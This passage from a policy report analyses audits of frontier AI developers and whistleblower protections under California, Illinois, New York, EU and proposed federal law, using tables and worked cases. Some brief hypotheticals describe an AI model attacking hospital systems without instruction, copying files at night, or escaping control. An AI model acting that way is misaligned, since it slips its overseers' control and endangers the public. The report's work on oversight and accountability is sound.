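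The objection is much stronger against model evaluations than against compliance audits. A compliance audit checks whether a company ran a promised test, restricted access to its weights and told its senior staff about the results, which resembles the work auditors already do on financial and security controls. There is no comparable body of practice for deciding whether a model is safe. Illinois requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which suits compliance audits better than model evaluations. A legislature could therefore require compliance audits now and phase in mandatory evaluations, with an exception like the EU's for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. It should require those developers to explain their search to the regulator, or the exception will be too easy to use.

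Demand for audits may also create some of the missing auditors. New York City's law created business for algorithm auditors, although the Comptroller's findings suggest their work was uneven. Frontier auditing needs far fewer auditing firms, because only a handful of companies qualify as large frontier developers. Six companies have promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, which would also give auditors practice.

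The shortage will probably be worst among technical specialists, many of whom have worked for the developers they would audit. California's 12-month rule covers recent employees, but it may not apply to an audit performed only for Illinois, and it starts a year after the first Illinois audits are due to begin. Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of that bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. That is a lot to spend on a register, but AB 1405 lets the state recover its reasonable costs from auditors, who can pass them on to their clients. The sum is small for companies with over $500 million each in revenue.

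## Deciding which workers may report, and about what

Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks a developer once a year, but the developer's own staff may see a skipped test or an alarming result the day it happens. Whether the company can legally punish them for reporting it depends on what they report, where they work, and whether they are employees or contractors.

Most whistleblower laws do not cover dangers that are serious but legal, like those described in the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose routine safety test shows that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards its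 staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee then sends the real results to a government agency. As of June 2025, it was doubtful whether the law would have stopped the company from firing that employee, because nobody could say with confidence that the company had done anything illegal.

### How disclosure duties narrow the gap

SB 53 changed part of that answer in January 2026, because its ban on misleading safety statements made many such lies a violation of California law. The state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, already protected any employee who reports a violation of law, so an engineer with no safety role can now tell the attorney general that a published safety claim is false. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this increase in what employees can report as the law's major success on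 whistleblowing. Employees can also report that the company failed to publish a transparency report, changed its framework without justifying the change, or did not report a critical safety incident.

The gap remains when a company is honest or silent about a danger. It can remain even when the company lies, because SB 53 bans lies about only some subjects. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the financial damage is far below $1 billion. Unless the attacks could also kill or injure more than 50 people, a lie would probably break the law only if it concerned something in a large developer's framework, such as a test the developer had promised to run.

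### What each law protects

California has two layers of protection. Section 1102.5, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces, covers employees in any industry who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in lawbreaking and those whose relatives have reported it. It does not protect reports of dangers that break no law.

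Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, allows a "covered employee" of a frontier developer to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

Nobody yet knows how many people that definition includes. LawAI suggests that it could cover a large share of a laboratory's staff, and that this could include everyone who works on information security, because this part of the law counts a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property as a critical safety incident. A court could instead read the definition as covering only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. Workers also may not know whether their employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026,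 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information.

Section 1107.1 also uses different concepts to decide who may report and what they may report. A security engineer may count as a covered employee because stolen weights are lost property, but can't rely on the section to report poor security unless a theft could lead to a catastrophe. The danger must also be to public health or safety, so a model that could steal $2 billion without hurting anyone might not qualify, even though the statute would count this as a catastrophic risk.

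SB 315, which the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2026, copies California's definition of a covered employee and its protection for reporting catastrophic dangers. These provisions matter less in Illinois because the state's general law is broader. *Public Act 103-0867*, in force since January 2025, lets any employee tell the government about an employer's practice that they believe in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It sets no minimum number of casualties. SB 315 also amends the general law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new AI rules in good faith. Being a covered employee in Illinois therefore matters mainly for the internal reporting process that large developers must provide.

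The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so workers in New York rely on Labor Law section 740, which applies to every industry. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, section 740 covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors. They may report an employer's practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". New York therefore protects more people who report dangerous but legal practices than California does.

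The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer for the report. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The directive protects reports of breaches, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, but not reports of danger that involve no breach. This limit matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores a serious danger is therefore probably breaking the law. Each member state implements the directive through its own statute, so details vary.

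The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add a federal layer. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R. 3460. The U.S. Senate version, S. 1792, covers former employees and contractors as well as current ones. They could report:

- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security
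- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

The security provision would protect an engineer who reports badly guarded model weights before anyone steals them, which section 1107.1 usually does not. But the bill does not cover violations of state law, which contains nearly all the disclosure duties for frontier developers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend extending the bill to cover state laws on AI. Otherwise, a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 might have no federal protection.

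They would also delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. With those words in the bill, a worker would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response to it, and the employer could point to any token measure as a response. The bill reduces this problem by requiring only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Even so, a junior employee may know that a model is dangerous without knowing what senior managers are doing about it.

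### Four workers and two discoveries

The table applies these laws to four people in January 2027, when the New York and Illinois frontier laws are both in force. A safety researcher and an infrastructure engineer are employees of a large frontier developer, and a contracted tester works for it as a freelancer. The fourth is an employee of an outside organisation that evaluates the developer's model.

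Each worker first learns that the developer falsely claimed in a publication that testers could not get its model to help with a biological weapon. The testers had managed it within a day. Each later learns that the model could attack hospital computer systems without being instructed to, and that the safeguards look weak. This danger breaks no law. The workers have reasonable grounds for their beliefs and report them to a suitable public authority. For the evaluator's employee, the answers concern retaliation by the evaluator, not by the developer.

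| Worker | Discovery | California | Illinois | New York | EU | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | False claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | If it breaks federal law |
| Safety researcher | Legal danger | If catastrophic | Yes | Yes | Unsettled | If the response was inadequate |
| Infrastructure engineer | False claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | If it breaks federal law |
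| Infrastructure engineer | Legal danger | Unsettled | Yes | Yes | Unsettled | If the response was inadequate |
| Contracted tester | False claim | Unsettled | Depends on working terms | Yes | Probably | If it breaks federal law |
| Contracted tester | Legal danger | Probably not | Depends on working terms | Yes | Unsettled | If the response was inadequate |
| Evaluator's employee | False claim | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Probably | If it breaks federal law |
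| Evaluator's employee | Legal danger | No | Probably not | Probably not | Unsettled | If the response was inadequate |

The EU answers on the false claim are only given as "probably" because the worker would have to connect the claim to a breach of EU law, such as a failure to evaluate the model properly. The answers on the danger that seems legal are unsettled because a court might find that weak safeguards breach the AI Act.

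Whether the infrastructure engineer is protected in California depends on the meaning of "covered employee". An engineer who controls access to model weights has a fair argument for being covered, while one who maintains the cooling system has almost none. The argument would be weaker under Illinois's SB 315, which leaves property loss out of its definition of a critical safety incident, but the engineer can use the general Illinois law instead.

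California's Labor Code protects only employees, which is a more serious gap because laboratories often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. LawAI thinks a court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee. Section 1102.5 also counts a "client employer" as an employer, which broadly means a business that gets its workers from a labour contractor. A tester supplied by a staffing agency may therefore have a claim against the laboratory, but a freelancer probably does not.

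Illinois excludes contractors from protection only if they are free from the company's control, work either outside its usual business or away from its premises, and have an independent trade or business. A tester who works from home for several laboratories and chooses her own methods is probably excluded, while one who works full-time under a laboratory's direction is probably protected.

An evaluator's employee may know as much about a model as anyone at its developer. Gitau and colleagues point out that such researchers can see whether a laboratory has reported only its favourable results or designed a test that understates what the model can do. California's section 1102.5 bars their employer from punishing them for reporting another company's lawbreaking, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022). New York protects only reports about a practice "of the employer", so the employee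 would probably have to show that the evaluator was involved, perhaps by approving the developer's false claim. Illinois's general law has a similar limit on which reports about dangers it protects. SB 315's amendment does not specify whose violation an employee may disclose, so it probably covers the developer's.

None of the American laws clearly stops the developer itself from retaliating. It could cut off the evaluator's access to its models or insist that the evaluator take the researcher off the project. Many evaluators work with developers through partnerships without a paid contract, which makes it even harder to call the developer an employer. The EU directive goes further, because it counts early cancellation of a contract as retaliation and can also protect the organisation the whistleblower works for.

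Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it also protected contractors' employees. Naming evaluators in the statute from the start could avoid years of similar litigation.

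### How sure a worker must be

Suppose an engineer finds no record of a safety test and reports that the company invented the result, but another team had run the test on a separate system. Until 2022, New York would not have protected this engineer, because employees had to prove an actual violation of law, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. New York now requires only a reasonable belief, so the engineer would be protected if a sensible colleague with the same information would have reached the same conclusion. Illinois replaced "reasonable cause to believe" with "good faith belief" in 2025, so an honest report may be protected there even if the employee was careless.

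Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 departs from standard whistleblower law by demanding more than good faith. That criticism seems misplaced, because New York and the federal bill also require a reasonable belief, and LawAI describes the standard as generally friendly to whistleblowers. The standard requires employees to consider obvious innocent explanations before accusing someone, which is a modest demand on people with technical training.

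The belief that SB 53 requires of employees is a bigger problem. The law asks for reasonable cause, not proof, but an employee still needs some basis for thinking that the harm would be catastrophic. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, overstated this burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Employees may report a foreseeable risk, so the newspaper misread the law when it reported that in most cases the harm must already have happened. The incident definitions that require harm help determine who is a covered employee.

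### Fifty casualties in a single incident

An early draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The final threshold of more than 50 is easier to reach, but it is just as hard for an employee to estimate whether a risk would exceed it. The threshold can also exclude a risk with a higher expected death toll than one it covers. An employee could not report a model with a 90% chance of killing 40 people as a catastrophic risk, although the expected toll is 36 deaths. A model with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of only 10, but an employee could report it if a 1% chance is "material".

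The harm must also come from one of the listed kinds of incident, however severe it is. LawAI gives the example of a model that is very effective at helping people build conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. This falls outside the list because it involves neither a weapon of mass destruction nor a model acting without oversight. The list also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, unless the model has escaped control. It excludes all risks from lawful federal government activity too, which could include military use.

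Many of the concerns that employees raise are of a different kind. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, section 1107.1 would probably not have protected a report about child safety, because she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law.

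The requirement that the harm arise from a "single incident" narrows the section further. LawAI notes that it might exclude a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate events at different times. For example, a model that gave dangerous medical advice could kill 200 people in 200 households, with no incident causing more than one death.

The single-incident condition makes sense in the rest of SB 53 because, without it, a law about catastrophes might cover widely used products with small error rates, which other laws regulate. For example, a product that seriously injures one in every million of its 100 million users injures 100 people. The casualty threshold similarly limits expensive duties to the most extreme risks.

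Neither reason applies well to whistleblowing. A developer has lawyers and risk specialists to decide whether a danger passes the threshold. An employee has to make the same judgment privately, often with partial information, and could lose their job if they get it wrong. Protecting reports also puts little burden on the company, which only has to refrain from punishing the person who reported. A legislature can keep the high threshold for company duties and use a lower one for reports, as New York and Illinois do by applying their general whistleblower laws alongside their frontier laws.

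A lower threshold would bring officials more reports about dangers they have no power to stop. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. But the attorney general could pass the information to an agency or to legislators, who need to know about dangers that current law permits in order to decide whether to regulate them.

### Reports made as part of the job

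A safety researcher's job may consist largely of telling managers what is wrong with a model, so an employer could argue that a routine risk memo is ordinary work and not whistleblowing. Section 1102.5 rules this argument out by protecting disclosures whether or not they are part of the employee's duties, and New York's section 740 has a similar rule. Section 1107.1, SB 315 and the federal bill do not address the point.

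That silence matters most for covered employees, whom the statute defines by their responsibility for risk. They can rely on section 1102.5 when they report a violation of law, but they have only section 1107.1 when they warn a manager about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. A court should probably protect them in that case, because section 1107.1 expressly covers disclosures to a manager, and an exception for job duties would exclude many of the reports it was written for. If the statute said so explicitly, employees would not have to win that argument in court.

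These laws forbid punishing workers for making a report. Even if every memo a safety researcher wrote were a protected disclosure, the company could still dismiss them for bad work, provided it could show that this was the real reason.

### Protecting everyone or only safety staff

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, lawmakers narrowed the protection to covered employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the change concerning. The newspaper also compared SB 53 with federal laws that protect contractors in the aviation, car and rail industries and let workers there report safety hazards that break no law.

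Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower version. He said that as more people gain these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, and that laboratories were worried about their trade secrets. LawAI adds that employees responsible for safety incidents are likely best placed to assess the risks, so their reports should be better informed. For example, an infrastructure engineer who sees one alarming test result may not know that the safety team has already fixed the problem.

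The argument about expertise is reasonable but does not justify leaving other workers without protection. People outside the safety team can notice things it misses; an engineer might see a model copying files at night, for example. Requiring workers to reasonably believe what they report already excludes wild guesses. Officials can also ask the safety team about an engineer's report, but someone has to report the danger first.

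A legislature can address legitimate concerns about trade secrets by limiting who may receive a report. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill covers disclosures about dangers made to suitable officials or within the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. A competitor would learn nothing from such a report unless the government leaked it. SB 53 limits the recipients in much the same way, so also restricting which employees may report adds little protection for secrets. The excluded employees can still send confidential material to the state, because they may all report violations.

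Every employee in California can report a false safety claim or a violation of a company's safety framework, so SB 53 is broader than critics sometimes make it sound. The restriction to covered employees matters for dangers that break no law, and California did not previously protect workers who reported those. New York has let workers in every industry report such dangers since January 2022, so lawmakers who fear abuse could examine its court cases before copying California's limit. New York courts can also make an employee pay the employer's legal costs if a retaliation claim had no basis, which deters bad claims without excluding anyone in advance.

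## Making whistleblower protection usable: contracts, channels, proof and remedies

Employees whom the law protects may still keep quiet if a contract seems to forbid reporting, or if reporting could cost them most of their savings. OpenAI's exit agreements posed both problems. Until May 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. The agreement even forbade them to acknowledge that it existed, according to a Vox report quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars for many of them.

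The exit papers gave people 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity, but some versions expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee sought legal advice and declined to sign, OpenAI stopped mentioning cancellation of his equity and wrote instead that he would be excluded from future "tender events", the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can sell their shares for cash. He would have kept his equity but been unable to sell it at those events.

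Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign exit papers that banned him from criticising the company, even though nearly $2 million was at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Vox published its report on May 17, 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so, though his signature was on company documents from April 2023 that allowed it. Within days OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, said it would not cancel anyone's equity, and released former staff from their promise not to criticise the company unless the company had made the same promise to them.

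That June, Kokotajlo and 12 others signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The group also accused OpenAI of putting profit first, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories asked AI companies to drop bans on criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns openly, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. American lawmakers have since acted on parts of the first two requests but not on the last.

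### Contracts that keep people quiet

OpenAI backed down mainly because of bad publicity, not the law. SB 53 would now give a Californian in Kokotajlo's position somewhat more help. It bars frontier developers from signing or enforcing any contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company. Signing such a contract is illegal even if the developer never enforces it.

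However, Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and SB 53 protects only reports to officials and within the company. Under SB 53, a developer could still ask a departing researcher to promise never to criticise it in public, as long as the promise exempted those reports. Other laws might limit such a promise. To stop a company from repeating OpenAI's old terms, a legislature would have to ban companies from making equity that people have already earned depend on their silence about safety.

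The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act instead makes any waiver of its rights void, so a company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already reported. They cite a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, said that broad agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

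Under Rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalise a company for impeding reports to the SEC, including through an agreement, whether or not anyone kept quiet. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, which would cover any agreement that people "could reasonably" understand as restricting a report.

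That wording is better than California's. SB 53 bans contracts that "prevent" a disclosure, so a company could argue that a vague confidentiality clause does not prevent one. A legislature could also require every agreement with a confidentiality clause to state plainly which officials the employee may still contact. SB 53 instead requires a general notice of rights, either displayed in the workplace or given in writing each year. Companies owe this notice only to covered employees, so a company that chooses annual letters has to decide who is covered, and former employees may not be notified.

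### Arbitration clauses

Many employment contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration. Such a clause can keep a retaliation claim out of court, though it does not stop anyone from reporting a danger. Arbitration is usually confidential, allows few appeals and sets no binding precedent. If most claims went to arbitration, courts might take many years to settle who is a covered employee under SB 53.

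The whistleblower section of SB 53 does not mention arbitration, and California may have little power to restrict it. The Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked a California law against compulsory arbitration at work for this reason.

In 2022, Congress made an exception to mandatory arbitration for sexual harassment and assault claims. Eight engineers say SpaceX, which owns xAI, illegally fired them for raising concerns about harassment and discrimination. On November 10, 2026, an appeals court refused to send their case to arbitration (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). The engineers did not first have to prove that their harassment claims would survive a motion to dismiss (McKay, 2026, *SpaceX Loses Appeal to Force Sexual Harassment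 Lawsuit Into Private Arbitration*). An engineer with the same contract whose only complaint was about AI safety could not use this exception. The federal whistleblower bill would create another by forbidding employers to require arbitration before a worker seeks relief under it.

### Following a report from start to finish

Suppose Ana, a safety researcher at a large frontier developer in California, learns that her employer made a false claim in its published report on a new model. The company wrote that outside evaluators had tested whether the final version could help with biological weapons, but they had tested an earlier, weaker version.

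SB 53 requires large developers to provide a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. LawAI considers this quarterly duty the most important feature of the process because it gives the board an accurate picture of what worries staff.

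The company needs a two-way system, such as a numbered mailbox, to send monthly updates to an anonymous whistleblower. Even then, the content of a report can reveal who wrote it. If only three people saw the evaluators' test plan, Ana's managers can probably guess that the report came from her.

SB 53 also does not specify who runs the channel, so the lawyers who would defend the company against Ana might be the first to read her report. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide from two groups that campaign for stronger protection, recommends making the channel independent of management and the legal team, preferably under the board. The statute excludes an accused officer from the quarterly briefing but not from the investigation, and an independent channel would close that gap.

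SB 53 lets Ana use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under that section. A drafter should use the same standard for access to the channel and protection from retaliation.

Ana can go straight to the attorney general without reporting internally first. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline refers callers to the appropriate authority. Because a false safety statement breaks the law, California's general whistleblower statute protects her if she tells any government agency. If she had found a catastrophic danger that broke no law, SB 53 would protect only a report to the attorney general or a federal authority. SB 53 leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which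 receives companies' incident reports, so an employee who warned that office about a lawful danger might have no protection. A legislature could easily add it.

SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to reply to a report. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, the recipient must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, though an authority can take six months in justified cases. Ganz and Koch argue that people keep quiet mainly because they expect nothing to happen, and that deadlines help to counter this. They also want agencies to have technical experts available, because a deadline achieves little if officials can't understand the report.

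In Europe, Ana could write directly to the EU's AI Office, which opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the tool, describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. People can use it anonymously, answer officials' questions through encrypted messages and follow the progress of their report. The tool opened eight months before the directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, so early users had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection.

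### Proving why the company fired someone

Ana reports the false statement to the attorney general on March 1 and tells her manager about the report. On April 20 the company dismisses her, saying she missed deadlines. If she sues, California law sets out two steps for deciding why the company dismissed her.

1. Ana must show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. She must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not.
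2. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that it is highly probable, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

At the first step, Ana could point to the timing, a good performance review in February, and two colleagues who missed the same deadlines and kept their jobs. She does not have to show that the report was the only or even the main reason. At the second step, the company needs much more than a plausible excuse. In many other employment cases, the employer only has to give a lawful reason, and the worker then has to prove it is false.

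The company can still win. Suppose it had put Ana on a formal improvement plan in January, before the report, and had dismissed every other employee who failed such a plan. A court could find that she would have lost her job anyway, even if her managers were angry about the report.

The federal bill uses the same two-step test. A drafter who copies SB 53's version should change "proscribed" (forbidden) to "protected", since the test concerns activity that the section protects. The error comes from an older California law, which courts have interpreted sensibly.

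California's SB 497 also introduced a 90-day presumption. The company dismissed Ana 50 days after her report, so a court would initially presume that the report was the reason. Ganz and Koch describe a dismissal within 90 days as unlawful "by default", which slightly overstates the rule, because the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence. The presumption helps Ana because she reported lawbreaking, but SB 53's section on catastrophic dangers does not contain one, so a covered employee who warned about a lawful danger would have to prove the connection between the warning and the dismissal without it.

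Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add the presumption to the federal bill. One objection is that an employee who expects to be fired on Friday could file a report on Thursday to gain the presumption. This risk seems modest, because an employer that had already decided on the dismissal should have emails or reviews to prove it. The time limit can also work against employees, since a company could wait until day 91 to dismiss them. Ana would then lose the presumption but could still use the timing as evidence.

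If Ana had reported anonymously, the company could say that it didn't know who had made the report and so could not have punished her for it. She would have to show that her managers knew or suspected that she had made it. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting anyone whom an employer believes to be a whistleblower, so that it would at least be enough for her to prove they suspected her.

### Two disputed dismissals

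In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice president for product policy. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which is based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

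Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts who is right. California law probably did not protect her objections, but if it did, the timing would help her at the first step of the test. The result would then depend on evidence of when the male employee complained, who investigated, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints, among other things. The strict second step matters in such a case because the employer controls nearly all of that evidence.

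Devin Kim, who now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present to company leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job, so he has to rely on older California law. That may explain why his complaint describes the dangers of the company's chatbot, Grok, as future lawbreaking. He argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A court may find that too speculative. Under a law like New York's, which also covers serious dangers that involve no lawbreaking, he could have relied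 on the danger itself.

### What a worker loses and what a court can restore

Engineers at Anthropic report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. Suppose Ana earned that much, half of it in equity, and was out of work for 18 months before she won her case. She would have lost about $835,500, of which $417,750 was salary. The table shows how much back pay she would get, before interest, legal costs and other damages.

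| Rule on back pay | If equity counts | If only salary counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary back pay | $835,500 | $417,750 |
| Doubled back pay, as in the federal bill | $1,671,000 | $835,500 |

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already doubles back pay for some financial whistleblowers. But if a court leaves equity out of back pay, doubling the salary of someone paid half in equity only makes up for the omission. The omitted equity can be much larger for senior staff, who may hold several years' worth of shares they have not yet been able to sell.

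It is uncertain whether a worker could recover lost equity. Ganz and Koch think existing case law makes recovery likely. Gitau and colleagues, who include both of them, call the law on unvested equity "thin and contested" and cite *Shah v. Skillz*, a recent case in which a court held that stock options are not wages. Both documents recommend naming equity in the statute, which would take one sentence. Sayidali and colleagues would also have the statute list taking back equity as a form of retaliation. The same sentence could cover exclusion from share sales, which OpenAI also threatened.

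California's fine for retaliation adds little. According to LawAI, the state's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, which is about 1.2% of Ana's loss. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. The maximum fine is also far below the $1 million maximum penalty for breaching SB 53's publication duties.

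Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison in the worst cases. Federal law already makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, but this would not cover most reports about AI. Managers might well fear prison more than a fine that the company pays. But they might also hesitate to dismiss a bad employee who had once made a report, so legislators should probably try larger civil remedies first.

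Compensation awarded after two years of litigation does not help a dismissed employee pay rent during the case. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order, for example to keep their job while the case continues. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the court must consider whether the dismissal would deter colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

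Gitau and colleagues recommend adding such orders to the federal bill. The bill may already partly provide for them, because it borrows its complaint procedure from a law that protects aviation workers. Under that law, the Labor Department can order an employer to reinstate a worker once investigators find reasonable cause.

The procedure that the federal bill borrows from the aviation law also gives workers only 90 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill appears to give them up to six years to sue, but they must first file that complaint and wait up to 180 days for a decision. A worker who read only the six-year limit could lose the case by waiting four months to complain, so Congress should write a longer filing deadline into the bill.

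Even 180 days is too long for an employee on a work visa. Someone with an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers at these companies, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing visa sponsorship in response to a protected report as retaliation. Under their proposal, a worker with credible evidence could stay and work for up to two years, or longer if the complaint was still pending. States can punish an employer for threatening someone's visa, but only the federal government can let the person stay.

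### Whether these laws work

Ganz and Koch state that whistleblower protections are "extremely effective" and, in other industries, "surface 40% of fraud", compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal. The numbers match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which asked its members about 2,410 cases they had investigated. Tips first revealed 39.1% of these cases, and internal audits first revealed 16.5%.

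The survey is good evidence that people who notice something wrong are an important source of information. It does not measure the effect of legal protection, because it did not compare workers who had protection with workers who had none, so it is weak evidence for any particular statute. It also covers only frauds that someone discovered, and only about half of the tips came from employees. The rest came from customers, suppliers and others.

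Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales came closer to testing a law in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had revealed 17% of them. The share was 41% in health care and 14% in other industries. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so the False Claims Act often applies to them. It lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep up to 30% of the money recovered.

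Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The researchers also found that 82% of the employees who were named publicly said they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. Many people evidently reported fraud despite this risk, and the chance of a large payment is one plausible reason.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate that the Dodd-Frank whistleblower programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large SEC penalties, reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to such rewards. They compared these companies with others already covered by similar state laws, and inferred fraud from warning signs in company accounts because undetected fraud can't be observed. A 2018 study by Andrew Call and colleagues found that enforcement cases involving whistleblowers started sooner and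 ended in larger penalties, though whistleblowers may come forward more often when the evidence is strong.

Laws that only forbid retaliation have a poorer record. Richard Moberly examined the first three years of complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Some other cases settled, and some complaints were surely weak. But Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same two-step test as SB 53 and the federal bill, so a favourable burden of proof does not guarantee that workers win. Many lost before reaching the test, because they had missed a deadline or the law did not cover them or their report.

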